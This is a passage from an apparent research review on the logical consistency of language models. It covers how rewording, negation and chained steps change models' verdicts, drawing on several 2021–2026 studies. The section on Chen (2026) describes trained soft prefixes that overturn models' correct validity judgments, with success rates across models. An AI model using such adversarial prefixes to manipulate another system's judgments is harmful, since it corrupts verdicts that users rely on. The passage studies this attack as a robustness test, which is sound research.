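Another approach is to give the model each problem in two wordings and compare the results pair by pair. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with people standing in a line. The premises are statements like "Amy is in front of Bob", in random order, and the question is whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. The second version turns some premises around ("Bob is behind Amy") and reshuffles them. The lines had between 4 and 1,024 people, and each model saw 1,800 pairs. Their figures for GPT-5-mini, which answered with minimal reasoning, imply these counts:

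| | Reworded version right | Reworded version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 982 | 278 |
| **Original wrong** | 314 | 226 |

Accuracy barely changed, from 70.0 percent on the originals to 72.0 percent on the reworded versions, but 592 pairs (32.9 percent) had one right answer and one wrong one.

McNemar's test checks whether one wording is harder than the other. It leaves out pairs with two right or two wrong answers, since these don't favor either wording. If the wordings are equally hard, we would expect the remaining 592 pairs to split about evenly, with 296 of each kind. The actual split is 278 to 314, which gives a test statistic of (|278 − 314| − 1)² / (278 + 314) ≈ 2.07. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5 percent of the time, so 2.07 is too small to show that either wording is harder.

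An earlier version of the experiment had 4,000 pairs, included longer lines and used a different method to choose which premises to reword. GPT-5-mini got only the original right in 505 pairs and only the reworded version right in 803. McNemar's statistic was 67.4, overwhelming evidence of a difference in accuracy. But the share of pairs with one right and one wrong answer was 32.7 percent, almost the same as in the later version. McNemar's test detects a net effect on accuracy, so it can miss a rewording that helps on some problems and hurts equally often on others.

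### Sampling noise and the wording of the step

Some of those answers would have changed anyway, because the models sampled them at random. To measure this noise, Jiang and Zhai sent the original prompts a second time. They also measured the effects of reshuffling and rewording the premises separately. The table shows how often the verdict changed.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
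|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6% | 6.3% |
| Premises reshuffled | 7.4% | 8.9% |
| Half of the premises reworded | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| All premises reworded | 19.8% | 18.6% |
| All premises reworded and reshuffled | 20.3% | 18.8% |

Reshuffling adds only 3 or 4 points to the noise, while rewording every premise adds 12 to 16. But Bao and colleagues shuffled their rules and found that the effect of order varies a lot between models.

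Rewording may have had a large effect because the models used a shortcut. In the original wording, the person at the front appears only once, at the start of a sentence. A model that relied on this position would make mistakes when every sentence was turned around. Jiang and Zhai note that their questions allow shortcuts, but they don't show that the models used this one.

The length of the line matters even more. GPT-4.1 gave the two versions different verdicts in 2.5 percent of pairs when the line had 4 people, and in 32.7 percent when it had 1,024.

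Jiang and Zhai also reworded if-then rules, changing "If a and b, then c" to "c holds whenever a and b hold", with made-up words for a, b and c. Average accuracy on the two wordings differed by less than two points for each of eight models, but the models answered one wording correctly and the other incorrectly in 18 to 32 percent of pairs. Much of this inconsistency was probably due to guessing, because every model was close to chance on the original wording when there were 32 rules. With four rules, Qwen3.5-27B gave one right and one wrong answer in only 3 percent of pairs.

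### Different vocabulary and nonsense words

Replacing "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right" leaves the structure of the problem unchanged, but GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original versions fell from 93.1 to 70.9 percent. It said "yes" to 78 percent of the left/right questions, although "yes" was correct for only half. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy rose from 81.4 to 86.2 percent.

Nonsense words were a problem only in some phrasings. Qwen3.5-27B got 87.1 percent right when the steps described people as "more zorbic" or "less zorbic" than each other. When the steps described them as "vorpward" or "morpward" of each other, it got only 54.6 percent of the reworded versions right, even though the prompt explained that the two words were converses. "More … than" indicates an ordering whatever word fills the gap, but a reader has to work out that "vorpward of" behaves like "in front of".

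### The wording of the question

Hasan and colleagues asked about each step in five ways without changing the step itself. They also asked a negated version of each question, which reverses the correct answer. Their 14,320 prompts cover 13 patterns of inference, ten valid and three invalid. One valid example goes from "Savir must be at the party" to "it is probable that Savir will be at the party". They ran each of 29 models once per prompt at temperature zero, where a model chooses its most likely answer, so sampling noise should be small.

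| Question | Accuracy | Negated question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true that…? | 71.0% | Is it false that…? | 58.4% |
| Is it correct that…? | 69.9% | Is it incorrect that…? | 56.0% |
| Is it probable that…? | 71.4% | Is it not probable that…? | 56.5% |
| Is it valid to conclude that…? | 67.6% | Is it invalid to conclude that…? | 48.8% |
| Does it follow that…? | 67.7% | Does it not follow that…? | 29.2% |

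Without negation, the five questions gave almost the same accuracy. Similarly, swapping "infer" for "deduce" made little difference in the study by Holliday and colleagues. The five accuracies are averages over all models and steps, so more individual verdicts may have changed than the averages suggest.

Accuracy was far below chance on "Does it not follow that…?" The strongest models, Gemma 4 31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, fell furthest, each scoring 60 or more points lower on it than on the other negated questions. Over "does it follow" and "does it not follow" together, they scored 50 or 51 percent, which is what a model gets if it answers both questions the same way.

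People might well do that too, since "does it not follow that…?" can be a rhetorical question that invites a "yes". To test this explanation, Hasan and colleagues compared "incorrect" and "invalid" with "not correct" and "not valid". Average accuracy was 52.3 percent with the prefixed words and 33.6 percent with "not". Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 78.5 to 17.5 percent. If we score its "not" answers as replies to the question without the "not", it gets 82.5 percent right. So most of the drop probably comes from how it read the question rather than from a change in its judgment of the step.

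Changing the content of the step usually had little effect on accuracy. Accuracy varied by an average of 3.4 points between activities such as a party and a meeting. For 23 of the 29 models, replacing the letters X and Y with names from any of seven nationality groups changed accuracy by at most 4.7 points. The main exception was DeepSeek-R1 7B, whose rate of failing to give a yes-or-no answer ranged from 46 percent with Indian names to 87 percent with Japanese names.

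Two other changes mattered more. One was whether the question asked about the first or second of two names. If it is probable that Savir and Ashwin will both be at the party, then it is probable that Savir will be there, and also probable that Ashwin will. GPT-5.4-mini accepted this step 23 percent of the time when the question was about the first name and 66 percent when it was about the second. This looks like a real inconsistency, because the order of two names joined by "and" doesn't affect the logic. The average gap across models was only 4.9 points.

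The other change involved the fallacy of inferring "probably A and B" from "probably A" and "probably B". Models rejected it 12.8 points more often when the premises were about two people attending a party than when they were about one person attending an event and giving a presentation. Qwen3-14B's rejection rate fell from 100 percent on the party version to 4 percent on the presentation version. Someone who gives a presentation at an event normally attends it, so if the presentation is probable, the combination is too. Accepting the presentation version is therefore reasonable for anyone who uses that background knowledge, although Hasan and colleagues treat the two versions as logically the same.

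### Learned prefixes and answer formats

In *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, Chen (2026) tested whether text-like input outside the step could overturn correct verdicts. The test used 256 syllogism forms, each in four wordings: meaningful words, repeated words, simple symbols and random strings. The models judged whether each syllogism was valid or, in a separate task, whether its premises and conclusion could all be true together. The correct answers follow traditional logic.

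Chen placed a "soft prefix" before each prompt, a short series of vectors in the numerical format that models use for words. The vectors need not correspond to any words. Chen trained them, without changing the model, until the model switched from a correct answer to a chosen wrong one. The main targets were switches from "valid" to "invalid" and from judging that statements cannot all be true to judging that they can. Extra premises cannot justify either switch, so both are mistakes however one interprets the prefix.

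Chen then tested the prefixes on new forms of syllogism. With new wordings or rephrased prompts, the prefixes overturned 72 to 90 percent of the targeted correct answers from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 53 to 72 percent from Qwen3-8B, and 40 to 56 percent from Gemma 4 31B. Random vectors of the same size overturned fewer than 1 percent of Gemma's "valid" verdicts in these conditions. Each test had only six targeted forms. But when Chen repeated the experiment on Qwen3.6 and Gemma with four different splits of the data, the trained prefixes beat random ones in all 16 comparisons, by 37 to 99 points.

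The prefixes mainly created a preference for one answer. With them, Qwen3.6 gave the target answer in 96 to 99 percent of cases. Chen randomly varied whether A or B stood for "valid", so a preference for a letter can't explain this. Adding a fixed bonus to the score for "invalid" overturned 78 percent of Qwen3.6's targeted "valid" verdicts. Prefixes transferred poorly from one task to the other, overturning at most about 12 percent of targeted answers. But a preference for one answer doesn't fully explain the prefixes' effect. Simple formulas based on the original scores predicted Gemma's new scores fairly well but Qwen3-8B's poorly, so the size of the effect varied between syllogisms.

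The experiment shows that a strong bias toward one answer can override correct verdicts in all four wordings, but not that ordinary rewording creates such a bias. A user wouldn't type a trained prefix, and the ordinary neutral phrases that Chen tried changed no verdicts on the new forms.

### Steps inside longer solutions

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rephrase mathematical solutions, then scored both versions with two trained step verifiers (process reward models). The score changed by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the vast majority of cases.

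This stability does not by itself show that a verifier is checking the logic, because scores that depend little on the logic can easily stay stable under rewording. When Tiwari and colleagues replaced the question with an unrelated one, the score from Skywork's verifier typically fell by about 0.8, but the score from Qwen's mostly stayed high.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested whether rewording a step affects how well models find an error. They gave models 30-step logs of an AI agent playing a text game, each with one planted error, and asked them to find the faulty step. When DeepSeek V4 Pro reworded the agent's reasoning at that step in 285 logs, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose by 1.4 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 0.4, both within the margin of error. Rewording the step before it instead lowered accuracy by less than two points. Reviewers judged 56 of 60 reworded passages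 equivalent to the originals and the other four slightly different.

Both models found the error in fewer than 60 percent of the original logs, so their accuracy could have risen or fallen substantially. As with GPT-5-mini, the average could stay stable even if results on individual logs changed, because gains and losses could cancel out.

### How much does plain rewording explain?

A model can change its verdict even when the same prompt is sent twice, so subtracting those changes from the ones seen after rewording gives a rough estimate of the effect of rewording. Jiang and Zhai tested four models with both reworded and repeated prompts, using lines of up to 256 people. The table shows how often the verdict changed.

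| Model | Same prompt again | Reworded prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 7.1% | 4.1 points |
| GPT-5-mini, minimal reasoning | 21.1% | 31.5% | 10.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B, no reasoning | 18.2% | 24.8% | 6.6 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no reasoning | 30.5% | 41.0% | 10.5 points |

Rewording accounts for a quarter to a third of the changes for the three weaker models, and more than half for GPT-5. In the test with lines of up to 1,024 people, rewording and reshuffling together account for about two thirds of the changes for GPT-5 and four fifths for GPT-4.1. These shares come from a subtraction that is only approximate, because a new wording can make a model less certain without reversing its preferred answer.

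Reasoning before answering removes most of this inconsistency. On lines of up to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4 changed 20.8 percent of its verdicts after rewording when it answered directly, 4.0 percent with low reasoning effort and 0.6 percent with high effort. With 2,048 people, it still changed 33 percent at high effort, and its accuracy fell from 94 percent on the original wording to 65 percent on the new one. Jiang and Zhai distributed the reworded premises differently in that test, so length may not be the only cause. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. For short steps, plain rewording explains very little of the inconsistency in models that reason before they answer.

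## Does a model that accepts a step reject its negated counterpart?

A model that accepts a step usually rejects its negated counterpart if the counterpart contains only one "not". In CRTBench, a benchmark by Gu and Chen, models contradicted themselves on 1 to 8 percent of such pairs. Models do worse with stacked negations, at least when they answer without reasoning first.

A negated counterpart can be the same step with its conclusion denied, or the same question in negated form. A model should never accept both a conclusion and its denial unless the premises conflict, and it should always flip its answer when the question is negated.

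### Five versions of each question

CRTBench contains 350 families of five questions. In one family, the premises are that if it is raining, the ground is wet, and that it is raining. The base question is whether the ground is wet, and the other four versions are as follows:

| Version | What changes | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Contrapositive | The first premise becomes "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining" | yes |
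| Double negation | "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?" | yes |
| Negated question | "Is the ground not wet?" | no |
| Passive voice | "Is the ground made wet?" | yes |

The families fall into seven categories of 50 each, including syllogisms, conditional fallacies and inferences with quantifiers (words like "all" and "some"). Some categories use other rewordings, such as expressing an "all" statement with "some". Models answer "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined".

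Gu and Chen ran the tests in April 2026, with two of the models at two levels of reasoning effort:

| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4-mini, high effort | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, high effort | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base question right | 98.9% | 96.0% | 98.9% | 92.9% | 98.6% |
| Contrapositive | 72.4% | 94.5% | 93.8% | 93.4% | 98.6% |
| Double negation | 84.6% | 92.3% | 93.1% | 95.4% | 98.0% |
| Negated question | 94.6% | 94.0% | 98.6% | 92.3% | 99.1% |
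| Passive voice | 98.7% | 98.0% | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| All five right | 60.3% | 85.4% | 86.6% | 86.6% | 96.9% |

Gu and Chen describe the four middle rows as the share of families where the model got both the base question and the reworded version right. That can't be correct, because o4-mini scores 99.1 percent on negated questions but got only 98.6 percent of the base questions right, over the same 350 families. The numbers are consistent if these rows instead show how often the two answers agreed, with a "yes" and a "no" counted as agreement when the question is negated.

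On that reading, the violation rate for negated questions is 5.4 percent for GPT-5.4-mini, 1.4 percent for GPT-5.4 and 0.9 percent for o4-mini. It is 3.1 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.4-mini's low family score comes mostly from contrapositives and double negations. Its answers disagreed in 80 contrapositive versions and 54 double negations, but in only 19 negated questions and 4 passives.

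### How much of this is real inconsistency?

The family score also penalizes a model whose wrong answers are consistent with one another, but this flaw matters little for GPT-5.4-mini. To be consistently wrong about a family, the model would have to get the base question wrong, which it did only four times. At least 135 of its 139 failed families therefore contain conflicting answers.

A bigger problem is that the contrapositive items contrapose a premise rather than the whole step, which changes the form of the argument, as in the rain example. In a fallacy family about dogs and mammals, this turns affirming the consequent into a different fallacy, denying the antecedent. A model that changes its verdict is still inconsistent, since the two premises are equivalent here. But it may accept contraposition when asked about it directly and just be worse at modus tollens. The gap between 72.4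 percent on these items and 98.7 percent on the passive voice shows that GPT-5.4-mini has trouble with the extra negations, the new form of argument, or both.

Double negations in the question raise a different problem, because "no" becomes ambiguous. Someone who thinks the ground is wet might answer "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?" with "No, it's wet", which CRTBench would mark as an error. The capital letters encourage a literal reading, but Hasan and colleagues found that strong models often answer "does it not follow" as if the "not" were missing. Some of the 54 disagreements may therefore come from this ambiguity. This explanation doesn't apply to every item, because the dog family puts its double negation in a premise and asks an ordinary question.

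The negated questions also differ in what they require. In the dog family, the premises are that dogs are mammals and that this animal is a mammal. The base question is whether the animal must be a dog, and the negated one is whether we can rule out that it is a dog. The correct answer to both is "no", because neither the conclusion nor its denial follows. This is a good test of whether a model treats "doesn't follow" as "false", but the second question doesn't negate the first in the way the rain example does. A separate category, nested negation, contains items with no premises, such as whether it is not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals. These items test how well a model reads negations rather than how well it judges reasoning steps.

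Even without these items, the evidence suggests that models of early 2026 rarely gave conflicting answers when a single "not" was added to a short question, but that weaker models that answered directly often changed their verdicts when several were added to the premises.

### Reasoning effort helps, except with quantifiers

High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4-mini from 60.3 to 85.4 percent of families. GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6 percent, but this hides large changes in both directions:

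| Category | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Nested negation | 50% | 94% |
| Conditional fallacies | 84% | 98% |
| Propositional logic | 86% | 100% |
| Quantifiers | 92% | 20% |

Accuracy on the quantifier questions collapsed because GPT-5.4 answered "cannot be determined" too often. It gave that answer to 5 of the 250 questions without reasoning and to 119 with high reasoning effort, and Gu and Chen counted all of these answers as wrong.

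Gu and Chen print no example from this category. Some items may infer "some" from "all", which modern logic allows only if the things in question exist, so "cannot be determined" could be a defensible answer. That would not explain why GPT-5.4 gave this answer to 38 of the 50 doubly negated versions and 24 of the base questions, but only five of the contrapositive versions. All three versions have the same correct answer, so GPT-5.4's answers were inconsistent in at least 33 of the 50 families, whichever logic we use.

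At high effort, GPT-5.4's answers disagreed on 19 contrapositive versions across the benchmark, all of them quantifier questions. Without the quantifier category, it got every version right in 97.7 percent of families, compared with 85.7 percent when it answered without reasoning.

Asking for step-by-step thinking in the prompt had almost no effect. GPT-5.4-mini went from 60.3 to 61.7 percent, well within the margin of error, and GPT-5.4's score did not change. The reasoning controlled by the model's effort setting did help.

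### Reversing a contradiction

Because contradiction is symmetric, "A, so not B" is valid exactly when "B, so not A" is. Swapping two contradictory sentences therefore tests contraposition more cleanly than CRTBench does, since it contraposes the whole step.

De Paiva, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Math Natural Language Inference*, ran this test on sentences from research papers in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. They wrote hypotheses that followed from each sentence, contradicted it or did neither, and avoided any that required knowledge of the mathematics. They then checked whether models still found a contradiction with the two sentences swapped. In 49 of 495 cases, about 10 percent, the verdicts were not symmetric. (They describe the total as five times 93, which would be 465 and give a rate of 10.5 percent.)

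That is a fairly high rate for such a simple requirement, but it's hard to say what caused it. De Paiva and colleagues ran each test once, so some verdicts may have changed by chance. They also don't give the rate for each model, even though GPT-4 recognized 99 percent of the contradictions in the original order and Llama 2 only 61 percent. People make this mistake too, and De Paiva and colleagues report that human annotators of an earlier dataset did worse.

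The models did better on an even simpler check, whether a sentence entails itself, failing in 3 of 2,312 cases. In a similar failure from a smaller test, the model's explanation correctly described the two sentences as identical but then concluded that neither entailed the other.

### How earlier models did

The first broad tests of consistency under negation used models each trained for a single task. In *BECEL*, Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2022) tested 14 such models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. They took sentence pairs in which the premise entails the hypothesis and reversed the meaning of the hypothesis by adding "not" or swapping a word for its antonym. The label should then change, so they counted a violation whenever a model kept the same label.

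Violation rates ranged from 16 to 77 percent on RTE, a small NLI dataset, and from 5 to 30 percent on SNLI, a much larger one. The lower rates on SNLI may reflect a pattern in its training data rather than better logic. Almost 68 percent of the training pairs with a negation in the hypothesis had the label "contradiction". A model could therefore pass most of the test by answering "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contained "not", without comparing the two sentences.

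*BECEL* also counted some cases as violations that weren't. For example, a model might wrongly judge that "Alex finished" doesn't follow from some premises, then judge that "Alex did not finish" doesn't follow either. The model has made one mistake but hasn't contradicted itself. In *Consistency Analysis of ChatGPT*, Jang and Lukasiewicz (2023) corrected for this by adding a second count, limited to pairs where the model judged the original correctly.

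| | SNLI, all pairs | SNLI, original right | RTE, all pairs | RTE, original right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13.0% | 1.3% | 11.1% | 2.1% |
| ChatGPT, two worked examples | 23.0% | 20.0% | 15.7% | 13.7% |
| GPT-4 | 8.5% | 1.7% | 7.8% | 6.8% |

The correction removes nine tenths of ChatGPT's apparent violations on SNLI. So even in 2023, ChatGPT rarely accepted both a conclusion and its denial, but its rate of doing so rose to 20 percent when the prompt included two worked examples. The samples were small, with 200 pairs from SNLI and 153 from RTE.

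Worked examples also led to errors in a test that negated the question. In *Assessing Step-by-Step Reasoning against Lexical Negation*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) gave models premises about an invented sport, for example that Judy Tate plays turboglide and that getting out at first happens in turboglide. After three worked examples, the models judged whether a sentence about her was plausible. When the examples used the word "plausible" but the final question used "implausible", the accuracy of LLaMA-65B, an open model from Meta, fell from 89.0 to 22.8 percent.

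Guessing would give about 50 percent, so LLaMA-65B was often giving the answer that would have been right for "plausible". It could handle the negated word, since its accuracy was 90.7 percent when the worked examples also used negated words. GPT-4 scored 56.7 percent before the swap and 66.6 percent after it. Its score before the swap was low mostly because it answered "no" to nearly everything about invented sports.

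These sports questions aren't strictly logical, because playing a sport doesn't imply performing every action in it. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that some answers labeled "no" should be "unknown". A smaller task in the same study avoids this problem by using chains such as "A is heavier than B, and B is heavier than C". LLaMA-65B's score on this task fell from 100 to 43.6 percent after the swap, and it answered "no" almost every time. GPT-4's score fell from 88.6 to 77.8 percent.

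### Is negation hard for models in principle?

Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, argue that errors with negation follow from what a language model is. A model assigns probabilities to strings of text. Consider two strings it might produce next, "Alex finished" and "Alex did not finish". The argument runs as follows:

1. One of the two sentences is true and the other false, so rational degrees of belief in them must add up to 1.
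2. The model also gives some probability to other strings, such as "Chris finished".
3. The probabilities of all the strings add up to 1, so those of the first two add up to less than 1.
4. The model's probabilities therefore can't be rational degrees of belief.

A similar argument applies to logical truths. Each should have probability 1, but a model can't give probability 1 to many strings at once. Asher and Bhar conclude that such models must make logical errors, and that errors become more likely as a chain of reasoning gets longer.

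The mathematics is correct, but it shows less than they claim. The probability of saying something is different from the probability that it is true. Someone who is certain that Alex finished is still more likely to say something else in the next minute. In consistency tests, the model answers "yes" or "no", and it can give "yes" a probability of 0.98 for one question and 0.02 for its negation without violating any of the steps above. In one of Asher and Bhar's experiments, the larger models made no mistakes on yes-or-no questions about contexts such as "there was no red car". Asher and Bhar suggest that this was easy because there were only two possible answers, but a verdict on a step also has only two.

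Their results on NLI are more worrying. They trained Llama 2 7B on ordinary SNLI pairs and tested it on negated ones. It was right on 90 percent of pairs without negation and 81 percent with a negated hypothesis, but only 28 percent with a negated premise. They then used the model's verdicts on sentences without negation to work out the rest by rule, which raised accuracy on the negated pairs from 46 to 73 percent. So this model judged plain sentences much better than negated ones. o4-mini's 99.1 percent agreement on negated questions suggests that not all models do.

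One of Asher and Bhar's formulas sets the probability that a negated hypothesis follows from the premises to one minus the probability that the original follows. This is wrong whenever neither follows. If the premises don't settle whether Alex finished, both probabilities should be 0, but the formula would give the negation a probability of 1. For tasks with three labels, they use a correct rule that swaps "entailment" and "contradiction" and leaves "neutral" unchanged.

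### What happens inside the model

Other researchers have looked inside models for the source of the errors. Their results suggest that models often represent a negation internally but don't use it when they answer.

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had six open models complete sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a…". The models preferred the right word to a wrong one in only 45 to 58 percent of cases, compared with 92 to 97 percent for the same sentences without the negation. Adding the negation shifted their preferences in the right direction at least 95 percent of the time, but the shift was often too small to overcome the association between "amphibian" and words like "frog".

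Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to the models' later attention layers, which move information between words. Switching off attention there raised accuracy on negated sentences to between 64 and 69 percent. They picked the best layer for each model after seeing the results, so these figures are somewhat optimistic. Even so, errors fell by less than 40 percent in every model, so late attention is probably not the whole explanation.

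In a related test of newer models, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026) added "not" to questions the models had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" The models repeated their original answer, here Madrid, in 37 to 71 percent of cases. The rate was 52 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. Inside four open models, the researchers found that negation weakens the original answer and strengthens a favorite alternative, such as Paris. A model still gives the original answer if it was very confident in it, or if that answer is itself the favorite.

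This fits the finding that repetition was more common when models were more confident. But the study measured answers to questions, so its high rates don't carry over to verdicts on steps. A model judging a step doesn't have to come up with an alternative to Madrid. The questions are also strange enough that a model might reasonably assume the "not" is a typo.

Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, studied a task closer to judging reasoning steps. Given "John did not visit PlaceA", a model judges whether "John visited PlaceA" must be true, must be false or can't be determined. They proposed that models check whether the two sentences describe the same event and, if so, whether both affirm it or both deny it. If one affirms it and the other denies it, the answer is "false". If the events differ, the answer is "cannot be determined" regardless of negation.

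Researchers tested whether part of a model's internal state represents whether two sentences agree by copying that part from one prompt into another. If it does, the swap should reverse the model's verdict. The verdict reversed in more than 99 percent of cases for both Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, as long as the sentences described the same event. Even small models can therefore compute simple negation, which counts against the view that they are incapable of it in principle.

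Natural sentences were harder. Doan and colleagues took 155 sentence pairs from an NLI dataset, each in four versions, with neither, either or both sentences negated. Qwen3-8B got 80.2 percent of the versions right, but all four right for only 54.8 percent of the pairs. The figures for Phi-4 Mini were 54.8 and 18.1 percent. If errors had fallen at random, only 41 and 9 percent of pairs would have been fully correct, so much of the difficulty comes from particular pairs rather than from negation itself. The proposed mechanism also doesn't cover every case. "No one visited PlaceA" rules out "John visited PlaceA", but a model that only compared events would find different subjects and answer "cannot be determined".

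Another possibility is that the model judges the step the same way both times but goes wrong when it turns that judgment into a "yes" or "no". Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, using open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They fitted a simple formula that uses the model's internal state just before it answers to predict whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. When they negated the question, the formula's score fell to 0.504, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

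They then compared internal states for the same input under different instructions, and removed from the formula whatever changed with the instructions alone. The corrected formula's score on negated questions rose to 0.827, as good as a formula fitted to those questions directly, so the internal states still contained the information about whether the hypothesis follows. In a similar test about whether an answer was correct, a model's verdicts on the ordinary and negated questions sometimes conflicted. In those cases, the corrected formula, applied to the model's state under the negated question, still predicted the model's verdict on the ordinary question with a score of 0.953.

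This explanation fits the study by Hasan and colleagues, where Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to questions with "not" made more sense as answers to the same questions without it. It also fits GPT-5.4's improvement from 50 to 94 percent on nested negation with reasoning, since a model that reasons first can work out the negations before it answers. It doesn't explain the errors with quantifiers, where reasoning made GPT-5.4 worse. The entailment test left out neutral pairs, so it can't show whether models judge consistently when neither a conclusion nor its negation follows.

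## Do the steps a model accepts chain together?

The steps a model accepts usually chain together, but general models from 2024 failed a simple chaining test in 11 to 30 percent of cases. Models that reason before they answer now follow chains of several links with few mistakes. This evidence comes mostly from tests of orderings, equalities and if-then rules, rather than from judgments about whether one statement entails another.

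To test transitivity, a tester asks a model whether A entails B and whether B entails C. If the model accepts both, the tester asks whether A entails C, and a "no" is a violation. Cheng and colleagues give an example that uses questions of fact. Macaw, a question-answering model, answered yes when asked whether a sparrow is a bird and whether a bird has feet, but no when asked whether a sparrow has feet.

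### Triples made with antonyms

Wu and Last built their triples from existing NLI datasets. They took a premise P and a hypothesis H, then replaced one word of H with its antonym to make a third sentence, H′. The model labeled all the pairs. They kept a triple only if the model gave H and H′ the same label in both directions, either entailment or contradiction. One of the four chaining rules then restricts the label for P–H′.

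They tested four small models that other developers had trained specifically for NLI. The table shows how often each model broke each rule on MNLI, a large dataset that the models had trained on.

| P–H | H–H′ | Violation if P–H′ is | BART | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | entailment | not entailment | 8% | 9% | 6% | 10% |
| entailment | contradiction | not contradiction | 29% | 27% | 26% | 35% |
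| neutral | entailment | contradiction | 3% | 4% | 2% | 5% |
| neutral | contradiction | entailment | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

One of the violations went as follows, with the sentences slightly shortened:

- P: Two economists at a university studied millions of car-accident claims.
- H: Two qualified researchers looked into car insurance claims.
- H′: Two unqualified researchers looked into car insurance claims.

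The model labeled P as entailing H, H as contradicting H′, and P as neutral toward H′. These labels can't all be right. If P is true then H is true, and if H is true then H′ is false, so P should contradict H′.

It's less clear which label is wrong. Perhaps the model should have labeled P and H′ a contradiction, or perhaps P doesn't entail H, since an economist could be unqualified to study insurance claims. H and H′ contradict each other only if they describe the same event, as NLI annotators usually assume. Otherwise, two different pairs of researchers could have looked into the claims.

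The models labeled 88 to 91 percent of the original MNLI pairs correctly. Ordinary mistakes on the third label could therefore explain the first rule's violation rate of 6 to 10 percent, but probably not the second rule's rate of 26 to 35 percent. Wu and Last suspect that the models rely on superficial cues. H′ differs from H by one word, so it often still looks a lot like P. In another triple, the premise is that regulation remains possible in the future, and the model labeled it as entailing "Regulation is a possibility for the past."

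The last two rules are easier to satisfy because they forbid only one of the three labels. A model that guessed at random would break them a third of the time and the first two rules two thirds of the time, or twice as often. But the real models broke the second rule at least 19 times as often as the fourth.

In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) propose a correction for this kind of difference. If a model satisfies a rule with probability s, and random guessing would satisfy it with probability c, the corrected score is (s − c)/(1 − c). For example, one rule is that a model that accepts A–B and B–C must also accept A–C. Only one of the eight possible sets of yes-or-no answers breaks this rule, so c is 0.875, and a model that satisfies it 95 percent of the time scores 0.6. Richardson and colleagues applied their method to next-word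 predictions rather than verdicts on steps, and found that pre-trained models did poorly.

Accuracy predicted consistency poorly in Wu and Last's study. On WANLI, a harder dataset, the models were 62 to 67 percent accurate but broke the second rule in only 12 to 17 percent of cases.

Some of the other results are hard to interpret because models mislabeled pairs or the samples were small. In one triple, the premise is about a girl who is "not at all fat", and the model labeled "not very fat" and "not very thin" as entailing each other. Wu and Last checked 100 pairs that models had labeled this way and found that 20 percent were mislabeled. The first two rounds of ANLI, a dataset that people wrote to fool models, supplied about 155 altered sentences each, of which a model labeled only 17 to 40 as equivalent to the original. Violation rates for the first rule ranged from 0 to 50 percent in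 these samples, which are too small for the rates to show much.

### Learning the links without learning to chain

A model can judge each step well and still fail to combine the steps. In *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality*, Yanaka, Mineshima and Inui (2021) trained BERT on two kinds of inference. The first depends on a verb. "Someone realized that a boy was playing a guitar" entails that a boy was playing a guitar, but the same sentence with "hoped" does not. The second depends on the rest of the sentence, as when "a boy was playing a guitar" entails "a kid was playing a guitar".

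BERT learned both. It was 99 percent accurate on new examples of the first kind and 89 percent accurate on the second. Yanaka and colleagues then tested it on combinations, such as whether "someone realized that a boy was playing a guitar" entails "a kid was playing a guitar". They also gave a sample of the combinations to people.

| Does the verb guarantee the clause? | Does the clause entail the conclusion? | Does the conclusion follow? | BERT correct | People correct |
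|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 100% | 98.8% |
| yes | no | no | 8.9% | 98.8% |
| no | yes | no | 100% | 44.9% |
| no | no | no | 100% | 99.6% |

BERT seems to have relied only on the verb. In one item in the second row, the premise is "someone remembered that a cat was playing with a device" and the hypothesis is that a boy was playing in the mud. BERT judged that the premise entailed the hypothesis in more than nine in ten items of this type.

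A test that counted only violations of transitivity would have missed this, because BERT accepted every combination in the first row. The errors in the second row aren't violations, since A can entail C even when B doesn't. For example, "Alex and Chris finished" entails both "Alex finished" and "Chris finished", but "Alex finished" doesn't entail "Chris finished". BERT's answers in that row were still wrong, because "someone remembered that" adds nothing to support the conclusion.

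More training fixed BERT's errors without teaching it to chain inferences. When Yanaka and colleagues added combined examples with just four of the verbs, BERT got every test item right. But accuracy also improved when they left out all examples of the second kind of inference, even though a model would need those examples to learn to combine the two kinds. They concluded that the models judge a combination by its resemblance to training examples.

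People had a different weakness. They often accepted that a man was jumping because someone believed he was.

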